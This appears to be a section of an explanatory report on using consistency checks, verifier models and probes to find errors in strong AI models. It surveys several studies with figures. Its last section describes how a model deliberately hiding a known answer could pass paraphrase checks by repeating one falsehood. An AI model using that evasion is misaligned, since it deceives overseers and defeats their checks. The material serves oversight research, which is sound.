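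Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, generalize this idea. Each of their rules pairs a relation between questions with a relation that must then hold between the right answers. With a paraphrase, the questions mean the same, so the answers must be equal. Other rules allow the answers to differ. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues mainly used rules without exceptions, so that every violation exposes a real mistake, and accepted that many mistakes would break no rule.

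They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. The engine rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position can't change who is winning. Across 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. For ordinary positions with the two sides swapped, it changed by more than 0.25 in only 0.01%.

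In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance. Even someone who could not judge the position could see that one of the estimates had to be badly wrong.

Letting the engine search eight times as many positions strengthened its play and cut the number of these failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but didn't eliminate them. A search designed to find failures found as many as nine times more than random sampling. A supervisor of a strong model may therefore do better to look for questions that cause conflicts than to reword a random sample. The share of the engine's mistakes that these checks caught is unknown, because nobody had the true value of each position.

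The paper also found that GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse over time, which is impossible for a record. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may avoid such simple mistakes.

### Larger models that break more rules

Larger models don't always satisfy logical rules more often. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, looked at next-word probabilities in models that were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Under their implication rule, a model that accepts "dog" as a way to finish "A Golden Retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". Their transitivity rule adds a second premise, that every dog is a mammal. Their negation rule requires a word to fit either a sentence or its negation, but not both.

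The table shows how often the smallest and largest model in each family satisfied a rule better than chance.

| Family | Implication | Transitivity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 12B | 80% to 45% | 81% to 40% | 19% to 19% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 69% to 50% | 53% to 35% | 23% to 23% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 83% to 64% | 76% to 56% | 17% to 21% |

At first sight this is good news for supervisors, since more violations should mean more errors to find. But Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and their scoring shows why. Let p be the probability that the model accepts "dog" and q the probability that it accepts "mammal". The rule fails only when the model accepts "dog" and rejects "mammal", so the chance of satisfying it is

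1 − p(1 − q)

Flipping a coin for each word scores 1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75, and a model must score higher than that to pass. A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 fails with 0.64 even though it favours both words, while one with p = q = 0.2 favours neither word but passes with 0.84.

Small models can therefore pass because they know little. Larger ones can fail because they prefer the more specific word, which people would often use to finish the sentence. In the Gemma 3 family, the broad word's probability was on average 0.17 higher than the specific word's for the smallest model and 0.24 lower for the largest. Preferring "dog" to "mammal" isn't a mistake, so a violation here doesn't prove that the model is wrong. To keep the guarantee, a supervisor should ask both questions outright and compare the answers.

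### A second model as a checker

Another remedy is to use a second model that may not share the first one's errors. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of them.

They used this to improve their probe, which reads a model's internal activations. In their cross-model version, a second model, the verifier, processes the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe reads the verifier's activations. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The table gives the average AUROC on self-consistent errors across four models and two datasets.

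| Training data for the probe | First model only | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Other dataset | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The verifier helped in all 16 comparisons, and it helped more when the probe was used on a new dataset. This is encouraging because a supervisor who doesn't know the answers must train the probe on questions people can grade, then use it on questions they can't. The study, however, only moved the probe between trivia and school science, and people know the answers to both.

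In all of these comparisons, the verifier was also larger than the model it checked. Tan and colleagues tested how much the size difference matters by trying four verifiers on the science answers of Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Weight on the verifier | AUROC of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.879 |
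| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 |

With the large verifiers, nearly all the weight went to the verifier, so most of the gain came from having a stronger model grade a weaker one. That isn't possible for the strongest model available, whose answers people are least able to check. The two small verifiers are closer to that situation, and they added only 0.01 to 0.02. Llama did slightly better than Qwen at both sizes, which suggests that using a verifier from a different model family helps.

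### Models that make the same mistakes

The usefulness of a second model depends on how often the two make the same mistake, and there is evidence that capable models do so more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. The score is

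(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. They are both right on 81% by chance, and they pick the same wrong option on another 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.3%. If they actually agree on 88% of the questions, the score is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or 0.36. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

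By this measure, Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion by counting how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This agreement was also higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

These findings can be reconciled with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues because the figures measure different things. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which the first model repeated an error, including those that the second model got right. If Llama got 75% of them right, the 9.6% would be about two-fifths of the ones it got wrong. Two models can therefore share few errors overall and still often give the same answer when both are wrong. The multiple-choice format also raises agreement.

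Shared errors matter when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models may also be more accurate, which could explain part of this, but the relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

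A supervisor can avoid the judging problem by comparing the two models' answers directly. If they conflict, at least one is wrong, just as with conflicting answers to two rewordings. But a weaker second model causes many false alarms. If a strong model is right 95% of the time and a weaker one 70%, and their errors are unrelated and never match, they will disagree on 33.5% of the questions (1 − 0.95 × 0.7), and the strong model will be wrong on only 15% of those. A more capable checker would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also be more likely to share the errors the supervisor most needs to find.

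### Consistency as a measure of philosophical judgement

Some questions, such as whether insects are conscious, have no agreed answers. Caspar Oesterheld wants to know whether consistency can measure how well models reason about such questions, and perhaps serve as a training target. His preliminary results are on the forum LessWrong.

Models in the experiment rated critiques from a dataset on conceptual topics. Oesterheld had models reword critiques and approved 398 of the new versions by hand. Each model rated both versions of a critique 20 to 40 times. The inconsistency score is the squared difference between the two versions' average ratings, with a correction for sampling noise. He divided it by how much the model's ratings varied across the dataset, because a model that rated everything the same would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

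He then compared inconsistency with how badly each model ranked critiques by quality.

| What varied | Number compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 |
| The prompt and temperature, GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 |
| The prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 |

All three correlations are in the hoped-for direction, but they are weak. Including an outlier that Oesterheld removed lowers the first to 0.19. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was also among the most consistent. The result for GPT-5 Nano matters most to someone choosing how to use a given model. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that the more consistent of two prompts was also the better one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

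The underlying relationship could be stronger, since the measurements for individual prompts were very noisy. But the experiment compares whole models and prompts, so it doesn't show whether a model's stable ratings are better than its unstable ones. Training for consistency would also bring back the risk of hiding the remaining errors.

### A falsehood that a model holds to on purpose

The errors discussed so far occur because the model can't produce the right answer. A model might also give a false answer when it could produce the right one, for instance because its training had rewarded it for hiding a fault in its own work.

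A model that is concealing an answer it knows would pass a paraphrase check. Rewording exposes an honest error when the new words lead the model to different knowledge or a different line of reasoning. But a concealing model only has to recognise that the wordings mean the same thing, which capable models do well, and give the same false answer each time. All the wordings then get the same answer, so the minimum error rate is zero.

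Repeating a false answer is slightly harder across separate conversations, because the model can't look up what it said before. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether some code is safe, it can always say that the code is safe. For a number, it needs a way to reach the same false value every time, such as always halving the true one. If it invented a new number in each conversation, the check would catch it.

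Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming that the truth is easier to keep consistent. Rewording a question hardly tests that assumption, because a model can easily repeat one false answer. Related questions test it better. Suppose a model calculates that a bridge will fail under 40 tonnes but reports that it can carry 60. A supervisor can ask for the force on each beam under 50 tonnes and for the strength of the steel. To stay consistent, the model must falsify at least one of those figures, and the supervisor can look up the strength of steel.

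A model that lies risks being caught when its answers conflict with a fact that someone can verify independently. Without such a fact, a capable model could keep a whole set of false answers consistent. A second model could still contradict the first if it knows the answer and has no reason to tell the same lie. Another copy of the same model is a poor choice because it may have learned the same reason to lie.
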